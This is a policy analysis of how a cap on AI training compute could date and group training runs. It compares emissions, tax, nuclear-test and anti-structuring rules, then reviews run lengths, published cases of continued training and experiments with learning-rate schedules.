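Airlines, shipowners and builders already have to assign emissions or income to particular years, though no AI law yet has to divide compute this way. Regulators in several fields have also spent decades dealing with people who split one large activity into small ones to stay under a limit.

### Flights

Under the EU's emissions trading system, an airline reports its emissions for each calendar year and hands over a tradable allowance for every tonne. Some flights are in the air when the year ends. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 601/2012* (2012) assigned each flight to the year in which it departed, measured in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The European Union's later *Article 51 General provisions* kept that rule, and Better Regulation's *Article 51 General provisions* shows it unchanged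 in the version applying from January 2025.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has a separate scheme called CORSIA, under which airlines offset part of their emissions from international flights. ICAO's *Annex 16 — Environmental Protection Volume IV* (2023) also dates flights by their departure time in UTC.

This is a start-date rule, and it produces odd results. A plane that leaves London at 11:30 pm on 31 December does nearly all its flying in January, but all its emissions count toward the old year. A plane that leaves New York at 8 pm the same evening takes off at 1 am UTC on 1 January, so its emissions count toward the new year.

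The oddities are harmless in aviation because flights are short. Even a 17-hour flight lasts 0.2% of a year, so an airline would gain almost nothing by moving it to another compliance period. A nine-month training run lasts 75% of a year, so the same rule could move most of a developer's annual compute from one period to another.

The use of UTC is still worth copying, because a developer may have data centres in both California and Singapore, where the local year ends 16 hours earlier. A cluster that performs 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month performs about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in those 16 hours.

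ICAO's CORSIA scheme temporarily exempts new airlines from offsetting emissions, but an operator is a "new entrant" only if no part of its activity continues another operator's. An airline therefore can't move its old routes into a new company and claim the exemption. Similar wording in a compute cap could stop a developer from moving a half-trained model into a new subsidiary to get a second allowance.

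### Voyages

EU law has used two different rules to assign data from ship voyages that span two calendar years. *Regulation (EU) 2015/757* (2015) originally assigned all the data from such a voyage to the first year. In May 2023, *Regulation (EU) 2023/… amending Regulation (EU) 2015/757* (2023) replaced this start-date rule with an accrual rule. The consolidated text of *Regulation (EU) 2015/757 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) now requires companies to account for the data "under the year concerned".

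According to the European Maritime Safety Agency's *FAQ*, if a voyage starts in December 2024 and ends in February 2025, the company reports the emissions up to 31 December for 2024 and the rest for 2025. The German Emissions Trading Authority's *How should emissions be shown in the emissions report* gives the same answer for a voyage from 22 December to 8 January. Both assign each year the emissions monitored in that year, rather than a share based on the number of days. If the ship in the German example spent most of its January days at anchor, December would have 10 of the 18 days but far more than ten eighteenths of the emissions.

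The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2015/757* (2019) suggested the same division to match the reporting periods of the International Maritime Organization's data system and save companies paperwork. At the time, companies only had to report their emissions. The 2023 amendment changed the dating rule and also brought shipping into the carbon market, but its recitals give no separate reason for the new rule, so they don't show that the EU changed it to prevent gaming.

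The change came in time to affect what companies pay, because the European Commission is phasing in the carbon market. Companies need allowances for 40% of their 2024 emissions, 70% of their 2025 emissions and 100% after that. Suppose a voyage causes 1,000 tonnes of covered emissions in December 2024 and another 1,000 in early 2025. The old start-date rule would have required 800 allowances and a completion-date rule 1,400, while the accrual rule requires 1,100. The old rule would have rewarded companies for leaving port before New Year, just as a start-date rule rewards developers for starting training runs before their compute allowance shrinks.

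Accrual requires better records. According to the European Commission's guidance *The EU ETS and MRV Maritime* (2024), companies normally record each voyage's fuel use and the date and hour of departure and arrival. They can measure fuel using delivery notes and periodic tank checks, daily tank readings at sea, or flow meters, or they can measure the exhaust gas directly. A delivery note shows only how much fuel the ship took on, so the company presumably also needs a reading at about midnight on 31 December to work out how much the ship had burned by then. A compute regulator would need the equivalent reading from a cluster's logs.

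The shipping company then has until 31 March to submit a verified report and until 30 September to hand over allowances. If it emitted more than it expected, it can buy more allowances. A developer with a fixed, non-tradable compute allowance couldn't do that, so it would need warnings during the year. If a ship moves from one company to another, the first company reports the emissions for its part of the year. The same rule would be sensible for a training run that one company takes over from another.

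Under the shipping rules, a voyage ends at a port of call, where the ship loads or unloads cargo or passengers. A stop only to refuel, make repairs, change crew or shelter from bad weather doesn't count, however long it lasts. A cap on single runs could also classify pauses by their purpose, so that a pause to replace broken chips would never end a run.

But it can be easy to give a stop a qualifying purpose. EMSA confirms that there is no minimum amount of cargo, so a ship can end a voyage by unloading one container. Companies need allowances for only half the emissions on a voyage between an EU port and a foreign port, and for none on a voyage between two foreign ports. Suppose a container ship emits 10,000 tonnes from Singapore to Tanger Med in Morocco, and another 1,000 from there to Rotterdam. If the stop in Morocco ended the first voyage, the company would eventually need 500 allowances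 instead of 5,500.

The EU therefore lists nearby ports where this kind of evasion is most likely. A container ship's stop at a listed port doesn't end its voyage, so nobody has to prove why the ship stopped there. To be listed, a port must be within 300 nautical miles of an EU port, and more than 65% of its container traffic must be transhipment, the transfer of containers from one ship to another. The Commission reviews the list every two years.

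The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2015/757 and (EU) 2023/1805* (July 2026) would change many reporting duties but keep the general rule for voyages that cross a year end. It would also define a moored ship's time at berth as running from the first mooring line ashore to the last. A start-date rule for training would need a similarly observable event.

Emissions from one voyage don't make the next one more powerful, so the shipping rules have no need for anything like a lineage total.

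### Long-term contracts

A construction company may spend years on one bridge, but it owes income tax every year. Before 1986, many American contractors reported no taxable profit on a contract until they had finished the work. Large defence contractors used this completion-date rule to postpone tax for years while reporting profits to their shareholders.

Congress responded with section 460 of the Internal Revenue Code, part of the Tax Reform Act of 1986. Contractors first had to report 40% of a contract's income as the work progressed, then 70%, then 90% and finally, under a 1989 law, all of it. Home builders and small contractors got exceptions.

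The method is called percentage of completion. At the end of each year, the contractor divides the costs so far by the estimated total cost and reports that share of the contract price as revenue. When the contract is complete, the contractor redoes this calculation for every past year using the actual figures, a step called "look-back".

A hypothetical two-year contract has a price of $120 million and an estimated cost of $80 million. The contractor spends $40 million in year one.

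| | Estimated total cost: $80m | True total cost: $100m | True total cost: $64m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share completed in year one | 50% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Year-one revenue | $60m | $48m | $75m |
| Year-one profit | $20m | $8m | $35m |

The contractor reports a profit of $20 million for year one. If the true cost turns out to be $100 million, it has paid tax on $12 million a year early. The tax on that amount is $2.52 million at a 21% rate, so the government owes the contractor $126,000, which is one year's interest at 5%. If the true cost is $64 million, the contractor has paid tax on $15 million a year late and owes $157,500 in interest. The look-back doesn't reopen the year-one tax bill, because the year-two return covers whatever remains of the total profit.

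Section 460 is therefore an accrual rule with a true-up that uses costs where a compute cap would use FLOP. Compute is easier to handle because a developer can measure December's FLOP without knowing how large the run will become, while a contractor must estimate the total cost to calculate the share completed. The developer needs an estimate only if the regulator reserves allowance in advance.

Interest is an attractive way to treat honest errors because it applies to errors in either direction and nobody has to prove fault. Under a growing cap, though, the rate would have to be much higher than in tax law. Suppose a developer exceeds its year-one allowance by 10²⁶ FLOP, and the excess is deducted from its year-two allowance. If allowances grow by 58%, 10²⁶ FLOP is a smaller share of the year-two allowance, so the developer would have to give up 1.58 × 10²⁶ FLOP to lose an equal share, which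 amounts to 58% interest.

The look-back has taken a lot of work to correct small errors. In 1997 Congress allowed contractors to skip it if their estimated cumulative income was within 10% of the true figure for every earlier year of the contract.

The tax rules also deal with disputed start and finish dates. A contract starts when the contractor first incurs costs other than bidding and negotiating costs. It is complete when the customer accepts the finished work, or earlier if the customer is already using it and the contractor has incurred at least 95% of the costs. The earlier date prevents a contractor from keeping a contract open by leaving one small job undone.

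Applied to training, the 95% test would stop a developer from holding a run open with 1% of its cluster. But the test works for a bridge because the contract specifies the finished product, whereas a developer that keeps improving a model may have no planned total from which to calculate 95%.

### Grouped nuclear explosions

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons each. They left explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, to a separate agreement. Without that agreement, either country could have tested a larger weapon and declared it a peaceful explosion, since the devices were much the same.

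The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 set the same 150-kiloton limit for a single explosion. Canal builders wanted to fire rows of explosives almost at once, so the treaty allowed groups with a combined yield of up to 1.5 megatons. A group could exceed 150 kilotons only if the other country could identify each explosion and measure its yield. Explosions seconds apart are hard to distinguish from far away, so one oversized explosion might otherwise have gone unnoticed among smaller ones.

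Two or more explosions form a group if they meet both of these conditions:

- no more than five seconds pass between one explosion and the next;
- straight lines of no more than 40 kilometres each can connect all the sites.

These limits apply to each link, not to the whole group. Ten explosions in a line, each 40 kilometres and five seconds from the next, would span 360 kilometres and 45 seconds and still count as one group.

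The rule has been tested little in practice because the treaty didn't take effect until December 1990. By then the United States had long since ended its programme, and the Soviet Union had carried out its last peaceful explosion in 1988.

Its two limits resemble a cap on single runs combined with a lineage ceiling. Linking each event to the next would suit a chain of training runs, but the time limit would not. An explosion six seconds after the previous one can safely count as separate because the earlier explosion adds nothing to its yield, but a developer that waits six months before resuming from a checkpoint keeps all the benefit of the earlier run.

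### Construction projects and air permits

American air-pollution law has to deal with projects that build on one another. Under the Clean Air Act, a large factory generally needs a permit, and often modern pollution controls, before making a change that significantly increases its emissions. For nitrogen oxides, the usual threshold is 40 tons a year, so a company planning an expansion that would add 90 tons a year could try to avoid the permit by presenting it as three projects of 30 tons each.

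The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at first relied heavily on signs of a common plan. A 1993 memo about a 3M research site in Maplewood, Minnesota, listed several: applications filed close together, the way the company funded the projects, its forecasts of demand and production, and what its representatives said about their plans. The EPA would also consider whether the projects made economic sense separately. Officials therefore had many kinds of evidence to use, but companies found the results hard to predict.

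In 2009 the EPA adopted a narrower interpretation. It would combine projects only if they were "substantially related", meaning that they depended on each other technically or economically, or that one would lose much of its benefit without the other. Being close in time was not enough. It would also presume that projects three or more years apart were separate, though evidence could rebut this. The agency suspended the policy within weeks, after an environmental group challenged it, and didn't reinstate it until 2018.

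Courts have faced a similar question about when separate facilities count as a single pollution source. In *Summit Petroleum v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court considered gas wells spread over about 43 square miles and the plant that processed their gas. The EPA had treated them as one source partly because they worked together. The court ruled that the word "adjacent" in the regulations referred to the physical distance between facilities, not to whether they worked together. A compute law intended to combine related runs would need to define that relationship explicitly, because a court might not read it into a word such as "continuous" or "consecutive".

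A factory is a closer comparison for training than a ship, because each factory project adds to existing equipment. But factory projects can be related in many ways, and officials have to judge how much each depends on the others. It is simpler to establish whether a run started from a particular checkpoint, provided the records are honest. The permit rules also concern the increase in yearly emissions, not everything the factory has emitted since it opened, so they have no equivalent of a lineage total.

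### Cash reports

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The rule, which dates from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, helps investigators find criminal money, but drug dealers soon learned to avoid it by making several smaller deposits. As a partial solution, a bank must treat one person's cash deposits as a single transaction if it knows they add up to more than $10,000 in a business day.

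That rule doesn't cover deposits made on different days or at different banks, so in 1986 Congress made it an offence to "structure" transactions to evade the reports. Someone who deposits $9,500 on each of three days to avoid a report commits the offence, even though every deposit is below the threshold. The same deposits are legal if they are simply what a shop took in.

Purpose has been persistently hard to prove. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler with a large casino debt had bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each from several banks. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, holding that the government had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, not just that he was avoiding the reports. Congress removed that requirement later that year.

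In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring cases in which the Internal Revenue Service had seized money, and found that about nine in ten involved lawfully earned funds. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. A purpose test can catch evasion that no fixed window would, but investigators may still find it easiest to pursue people whose patterns look suspicious even though they have committed no larger crime.

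A similar offence for training could cover a developer that divided its computing workloads between several accounts. But a developer that plans its runs to stay within a cap is complying with the law, so an offence of deliberately staying below the limit would make no sense. The law would have to define evasion as presenting one training effort as several, which would still require a definition of a single effort.

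### Proximity, dependence and intent

Tests of proximity, technical dependence and intent give different results for the same training runs. The table assumes a proximity test that combines runs on the same cluster if they are less than 30 days apart.

| Hypothetical case | Proximity | Dependence | Intent to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer resumes from its own checkpoint after six months, to stay under a single-run cap | Separate | Combined | Combined, if the regulator can prove it |
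| A developer trains two unrelated models in the same week | Combined | Separate | Separate |
| A second company downloads a model a year later and trains it further for its own purposes | Separate | Combined | Separate |
| A developer trains a student on an older model's outputs to avoid a lineage ceiling | Separate | Depends on whether outputs count | Combined, if the regulator can prove it |

A proximity test is simple to apply, and developers can predict its result, which also makes it easy to avoid by waiting. An intent test covers the developer that waits, but not the second company, whose model has just as much compute behind it. A dependence test best matches the concern behind a lineage ceiling, but it misses the student model if it considers only inherited weights.

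Gaps in time are less informative about training runs than about projects in the other fields. A three-year gap between two factory projects is some evidence that the company didn't plan them together, but the same gap between training runs is little evidence about whether the second builds on the first, because the developer can save a checkpoint indefinitely.

Even so, a long enough window could work fairly well under a growing cap, because the single-run limit rises while the developer waits. The formula for repeated use of yearly allowances, g/(g − 1), also applies here, where g is the factor by which the limit grows between runs. Suppose the limit grows by 58% a year and a developer uses all of it for each run. With six-month runs and 30-day gaps, a new run could start about every seven months, and the total compute in the model's lineage would approach 4.3 times the latest limit. If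 runs had to start at least three years apart, the total could never exceed 1.34 times the limit. However, this rule would ban full-sized continued training for three years, even for developers who aren't trying to evade the cap.

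## How long training runs last and how often models are continued

A rule for runs that cross a year end matters more if such runs are common, and a lineage rule matters more if developers often build on old checkpoints. Public records show roughly how long large runs last, but they contain only scattered examples of continued training.

### The record of run lengths

The main evidence comes from Epoch AI's analysis of a database of notable AI models. The analysis covers the 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by compute when they came out and for which Epoch AI had an estimate of training time. Epoch AI fitted a line to the logarithm of training time against publication date and found that training times grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5).

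On that trend, runs would reach 8.6 months, Epoch AI's estimate of the longest worthwhile run, in May 2027. At the same rate, a typical frontier run would last about 7.5 months in December 2026. That figure is extrapolated from the trend, and the interval around the May 2027 date is wide, from August 2025 to September 2029.

No newer measurement of run length is known. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives recent growth rates for frontier training compute (5x a year) and chip performance per dollar (1.49x a year), but no figure for run length.

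Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes that training runs can practically last no more than a year. It compares the compute used to train frontier models with what the same hardware could have supplied in a year. Only 19 of its 42 models had estimates of both compute and duration. Actual compute grew by a factor of 4.8 a year and the one-year potential by a factor of 3.2, so the two trends would meet in March 2029. The first analysis's trend would reach 12 months about ten months earlier. If runs could last three years, the trends would meet in 2031.

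The same analysis attributes about a third of the growth in training compute to longer runs. That seems high, because run length grew 1.4 times a year while compute grew 4.8 times, which makes longer runs only about a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

### Why waiting can beat starting now

The nine-month figure comes from a simple economic model by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. A developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, T, and must choose a start time, S. A later start buys better chips, but an earlier one leaves more time to use them. If performance per dollar grows at a continuous rate g per year, the compute the developer gets by the deadline is proportional to

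e^(gS) × (T − S)

A short delay raises the first factor by a proportion g per year of delay and lowers the second by a proportion 1/(T − S) per year. These effects are equal when T − S = 1/g, so the best run lasts 1/g years. A longer run achieves less than one that starts later, lasts 1/g years and finishes on the same day.

The result then depends on what g includes. At 2022 growth rates, it is 3.6 years if g includes only better chips, 1.2 years if it also includes better algorithms, and 6.5 months if it includes growing budgets as well.

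Epoch AI's later estimate assumes that chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3. Then g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.40, and the best run lasts 1/g = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The estimate leaves out growing budgets because a developer can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run. Using November's figure of 1.49 for chips would shorten the best run to 8.0 months.

The formula also gives the cost of missing the optimum. These figures are calculations from Epoch AI's growth rates:

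| Length of run | Progress by the deadline, compared with the best run |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A developer loses only 6% by training for six or twelve months instead of nine, so nine months is not much of a barrier to longer runs, but two years is.

In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer keeps buying chips during the run but sticks with the algorithms it started with. With the 2022 growth rates, the best run in that case lasts 10.2 months. They also concede that the model doesn't suit a developer who rents a small part of a large cloud. Such a developer should wait as long as possible and then train briefly on many chips.

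### Whether developers behave this way

A group of students tested the model in a 2023 mentorship programme run with Epoch AI's own researchers. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* began with 746 training runs but could use only 95, mostly because the others had no recorded length. The longest of these lasted six months, which ruled out the strictest version of the limit (5.4 months at the growth rates of the time) but was consistent with the other versions.

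The model fitted developers' choices much less well. It predicts that developers buy the best chips available when they start, but the chips in the sample were on average 2.54 years old, which roughly halved the performance per dollar. It also predicts that longer runs use worse chips, because the developers bought them earlier, but the data showed no such pattern. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, told the students that researchers don't plan around hardware progress because it comes in unpredictable jumps.

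Two of the model's assumptions probably explain the mismatch. It assumes that hardware improves continuously, but new chips appear every year or two, so delaying a run by a month usually brings no better hardware. It also treats the run as the chips' only use, but a company can keep using them after the run ends.

The students are more than 95% confident that the model misdescribes past decisions. Their evidence is weaker for the companies that a cap would target, because even their separate check on "large" runs included everything above 10²⁰ FLOP, about a millionth of the compute now needed to train a frontier model. Their projection that the longest run of 2030 would last about 6.6 months already looks low compared with Epoch AI's trend for frontier models.

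A commenter on *The longest training run* raised an objection that matters more for a cap. Developers save checkpoints anyway and can resume from one with better chips and often better training methods, so they gain much less by waiting to start a run.

### What a yearly cap would change

No known published analysis applies the model to a compute cap, but the model's formulas are easy to adapt. Under a binding cap, the developer is limited by permitted FLOP rather than money. Better chips make each operation cheaper but don't raise the number permitted, so hardware progress is no longer part of g. Better algorithms are still a reason to wait, and so is a growing allowance.

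Take an accrual rule, a developer that uses its allowance at an even pace, and algorithms that stay fixed once a run has started. If the allowance is constant, g is just ln 3, and the best run lasts 0.91 years, or 10.9 months. If the allowance grows at a continuous rate a and algorithms improve at a rate s, progress by the deadline is proportional to

e^(sS) × (e^(aT) − e^(aS)) / a

The start time that maximises this gives a run of length

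L = ln(1 + a/s) / a

At 58% yearly growth, a is 0.46 and L is 9.1 months. The cap would therefore lengthen the best run by about two weeks, or by a little over two months if the allowance never grew.

The effect is much larger if developers can upgrade their algorithms midway, as the commenter argued. Developers then gain nothing by waiting, and they lose any allowance left unused at the end of the year. Their best plan is to train one model continuously, which brings the lineage total to 2.7 times the latest allowance.

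Both date rules limit a run to one year's allowance, however long it lasts. Making the run longer adds no compute and leaves the developer with older algorithms, so these rules favour short runs.

A slow run needs fewer chips. At a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, using 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 79,000 chips for a year or 317,000 for three months. The slow run saves a great deal of money if the extra chips needed for the fast run would stand idle for the other nine months, but very little if they can serve customers, and the leading companies have plenty of customers.

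In that case, a cap could shorten runs. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used for frontier training grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If companies kept adding chips at that pace while allowances grew by 58% a year, the time needed to use a full allowance on one run would fall by a third each year, from nine months to six and then to four. The cap gives companies some reason to train slowly, but the growth in chips could easily outweigh it.

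### How often runs cross a boundary

A run of L months crosses a year end if it starts in the last L months of the year. If start dates are spread evenly, a run of up to a year has an L/12 chance of crossing one. With quarterly periods, the chance is L/3 for runs of up to three months, and every longer run crosses a quarter end.

| Length of run | Crosses a year end | Crosses a quarter end |
|---|---|---|
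| 1 month | 8% | 33% |
| 3 months | 25% | Practically always |
| 6 months | 50% | Always |
| 7.5 months (the trend for December 2026) | 62% | Always |
| 9 months | 75% | Always |
| 12 months | Practically always | Always |

When a run crosses a year end, the boundary is equally likely to fall anywhere in it, so on average half the compute of a steady run is used in each year. A start-date rule would therefore assign 37.5% of all compute from nine-month runs, and 12.5% from three-month runs, to the year before it was used.

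These probabilities are for a single run. A developer that trains large models back to back has a run in progress every New Year's Eve, even if each run lasts only two months. A regulator should expect the biggest developers to have a run that crosses the year-end in most years.

A cap would also change when developers start runs, because some rules give them a reason to wait until January and others give them a reason to train across the year end. The rate at which runs crossed the year end before a cap would therefore be a poor predictor of the rate under it.

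Training runs are interrupted far more often than they cross a year end. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook of Meta's OPT model, whose engineers couldn't train for more than a day or two at a time on 128 machines because of hardware failures. If a rule treated every interruption as the end of a run, a six-month run could count as a hundred runs.

### Documented cases of continued training

Developers that publish their models' weights often also report token counts, which can be used to estimate how much training they added. The estimates below use 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. They leave out reinforcement learning and the extra compute needed to process very long texts.

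**Kimi K2.5.** The Chinese company Moonshot AI pretrained its K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). The model has 32.6 billion active parameters, so this took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company then continued training from a checkpoint near the end of that run, using another 15 trillion tokens of text and images. Two further stages on long documents and videos added 0.7 trillion tokens. All the continued training together took about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the original run. The part of the model that processes images started from SigLIP, an older Google model, so K2.5 inherits weights from two companies.

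The two reports appeared in July 2025 and February 2026. These dates don't show how much of the second stage took place in 2025, which anyone applying an accrual rule would need to know.

**DeepSeek-V3.1.** In 2025 DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, made this model by training its V3 base model on another 630 billion tokens at one text length and 209 billion at a longer one. V3 had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so the added training took about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 5.7% of the compute used for the original pretraining.

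Cursor, an American maker of programming software, built the coding models **Composer 2 and 2.5** from Moonshot's published weights. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining, mostly on code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor hasn't published a FLOP total, but its employee Lee Robinson wrote in a post quoted by Digital Applied (2026) that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share of the compute at 85%.

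| Continued model | Compute behind the starting checkpoint | Compute added | Added, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²³ | 6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 101% |
| Composer 2 | 6.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 300% |
| Composer 2.5 | 6.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 570% |

The Composer figures are rough because they combine Cursor's percentages with a single token estimate for K2 and K2.5. If Cursor counted only K2.5's own stage as the base, its additions in FLOP would be half as large. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the one-quarter figure as a share of pretraining, which would leave out reinforcement learning. Either way, Cursor's additions are far above the one-third threshold in the EU's test for a new provider, and DeepSeek's are far below it.

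Most of the compute for Cursor's Composer went into the later stages, unlike the usual picture of a large original run followed by a small modification. A period total for Cursor would therefore include most of Composer's compute even if nobody traced which model it was built on. Moonshot doubled K2.5's training in a second stage, which is a real example of the growth that an allowance alone doesn't limit.

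Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that the newer model started from the same K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, so the lineage totals for both models include the compute used to train that checkpoint. The company also trains Composer on its customers' interactions and releases an improved checkpoint several times a day, so a completion date means very little for such a model.

The extra training seems to have helped. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, Moonshot reports 50.8% for K2.5, while Cursor reports 61.7% for Composer 2 and 69.3% for Composer 2.5. These scores are only roughly comparable because the companies used their own test set-ups. Controlled experiments are better evidence of what continued training can do.

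Developers do still train new models from scratch, though. Cursor is doing so for its next model with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. DeepSeek changed its architecture for V4 and pretrained the larger version on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That version has 49 billion active parameters, so its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. A new architecture makes it hard to reuse old weights, so few lineages are likely to run for many years as long as developers keep redesigning their models. A strict cap might change this, because each fresh start would use up more of a developer's limited compute.

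Developing a single product can also involve several branches of training. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other fields from the same base, then trained one unified model to imitate them. Whether the experts' training counted toward V4's lineage total would depend on how the rule treated distillation teachers.

### What developers don't disclose

In these cases, the added compute ranged from a twentieth of the original compute to nearly six times as much. We can't calculate from them how common continued training is, because nobody has a list of all the models.

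The leading closed developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, generally don't publish token counts, training compute or run dates. They rarely say whether a new model started from an old checkpoint. A new version might come from a new pretraining run or from a few weeks of reinforcement learning, and outsiders usually have to guess which from the model's price, speed and behaviour.

The public databases don't fill the gap, partly by design. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts distinct training runs and leaves out post-trained variants, so DeepSeek's V3 and the reasoning model R1, which DeepSeek built from it, are one entry. That is sensible for counting large runs, but it excludes the cases a lineage rule is meant to cover. Compute figures are also missing for many of the models that are included. Only 44 of about 70 notable base models from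 2023 had one.

Even companies that build on open weights may not disclose it. When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it didn't mention that the model was built on one of Moonshot's. The Decoder reports that Moonshot employees examined Composer 2 and worked out its origin, after which a Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss". Those employees were looking for their own model, whereas outsiders have no earlier model to compare when a closed developer continues one of its own unreleased checkpoints.

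The missing data could bias an estimate either way. Anyone can continue training a model with open weights, so a count based on open models might overstate how often developers continue training existing models. But a closed company can build on years of its own checkpoints without telling anyone. It also has the most compute, so a few unreported continuations could matter more than thousands of small public ones.

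## Experiments on stopping, resuming and merging training

If splitting a training run made the model much worse, few developers would do it, and a regulator could tolerate a loose definition of a run. Several research groups have measured how much worse the model gets. They wanted to update old models cheaply, or to start training without deciding in advance when to stop, and weren't studying compute caps.

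Most of these studies compare models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Lower loss is better, and the experiments can detect differences smaller than 0.01.

### Why a finished run is hard to continue

After each batch of text, the training software works out which way to move every parameter, and the learning rate sets how far. A high rate makes fast progress but keeps overshooting, so developers usually end a run with a low one.

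Large language models have mostly followed a cosine schedule. The software raises the learning rate from zero to its peak in a short warm-up, then lowers it along half a cosine wave:

rate at step t = low + (peak − low) × (1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2

T is the planned number of steps after the warm-up, and the low value is typically 10% of the peak. With that low value, the rate is 55% of the peak halfway through, 23% three quarters of the way through and 10% at the end.

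Pausing does not harm such a run. Suppose a developer stops halfway, on 31 December, and saves the parameters, the position in the data and the optimizer's running averages for each parameter. If training resumes in January at 55% of the peak learning rate, the remaining updates are essentially the same as they would have been without the pause.

Continuing a training run is difficult once it has reached its planned end. Hägele and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* that the final learning rate is generally too low for much further progress, but raising it again makes the loss rise sharply, and the model recovers slowly.

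In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) measured the jump in loss from raising the learning rate again. They took a model that had finished a cosine schedule on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of English text, and trained it further on the same collection. Returning the learning rate to its old peak raised the loss by up to 0.1, and doubling that peak raised it by up to 0.2. Since the text was the same, the higher learning rate must have caused the jump.

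*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains this by comparing the loss to a river valley. Height represents loss, and the model makes lasting progress by moving downstream. At a high learning rate, the model moves downstream quickly but bounces between the hillsides, which keeps the loss high. At a low rate, it settles near the river and hardly moves along it. Lowering the rate at the end of training brings the model down to the river and reveals the progress it had already made.

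They tested the valley picture by blending two checkpoints of a 124-million-parameter model in varying proportions. When both checkpoints came from a period of constant high learning rate, the loss fell and then rose as the blend shifted from one to the other, as height would on a straight line between opposite sides of a valley. When one checkpoint came from before the learning rate dropped and the other from after, the loss fell smoothly from the first to the second. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) found the same valley shape in a convolutional network, so it isn't unique to language models.

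### Schedules that leave a run open

A developer can instead hold the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lower it quickly at the end. Researchers call this schedule warmup-stable-decay. To extend the run later, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint from before the decay and continues at the same high rate.

Hägele and colleagues compared this schedule with cosine. For a model with 210 million parameters, the final losses matched almost exactly at several training lengths when the decay took up the last 20% of steps. Models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 46.2 on common benchmarks with the new schedule and 46.3 with cosine. The two schedules also matched in a run of 460 billion tokens. At 8 billion parameters the losses still matched, but the researchers had the resources to train on only 12 billion tokens, too few to draw strong conclusions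 about a full run.

They then trained a range of smaller models once each and ran three separate decays from different checkpoints of each run. The resulting models were about as good as models trained from scratch to the same three lengths, and used about half the total compute. Savings like these give developers a reason to use the schedule even without a cap. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* provides another reason. Its computer search for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss produced a similar schedule, which outperformed cosine.

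Wen and colleagues came closer to testing a split run. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and lowered the learning rate to produce a finished model at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. After each of the first two decays, they immediately raised the rate again and continued from the finished model. At every endpoint, the loss was within 0.006 of that of a separate cosine run planned for that length.

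Two full cosine schedules in a row did much worse than short decays. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens in each half ended with a loss 0.04 higher. Wen and colleagues suspect the damage comes from spending too long at a low learning rate, not from raising the rate afterwards.

An experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues does not fully agree with that result. They trained a 405-million-parameter model on three successive portions of one dataset, 100 billion tokens each, and found that repeated cosine schedules did about as well as schedules with a long constant phase. They also discarded the software's running averages between portions. The loss rose sharply each time, but it recovered immediately with the constant-phase schedules.

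Going back to a checkpoint from before the decay uses a little extra compute. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) note in *Anytime Pretraining* that a developer that continues training has to repeat the decay. Suppose it wants finished models at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, and each decay takes 10% of the tokens up to that point. The first two decays use 5 and 10 billion tokens and contribute nothing to the last model. They add 7.5% to the developer's period total but nothing to the last model's lineage total.

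### What newer work has changed

The most useful advance since 2024 may be a way to avoid the learning-rate decay by averaging the parameters from many recent steps. Averaging smooths out the bouncing, much as a lower learning rate does. In the 2024 experiments by Hägele and colleagues, it improved the models but didn't fully replace a decay. Meterez and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap by letting the averaging window grow with the length of the run.

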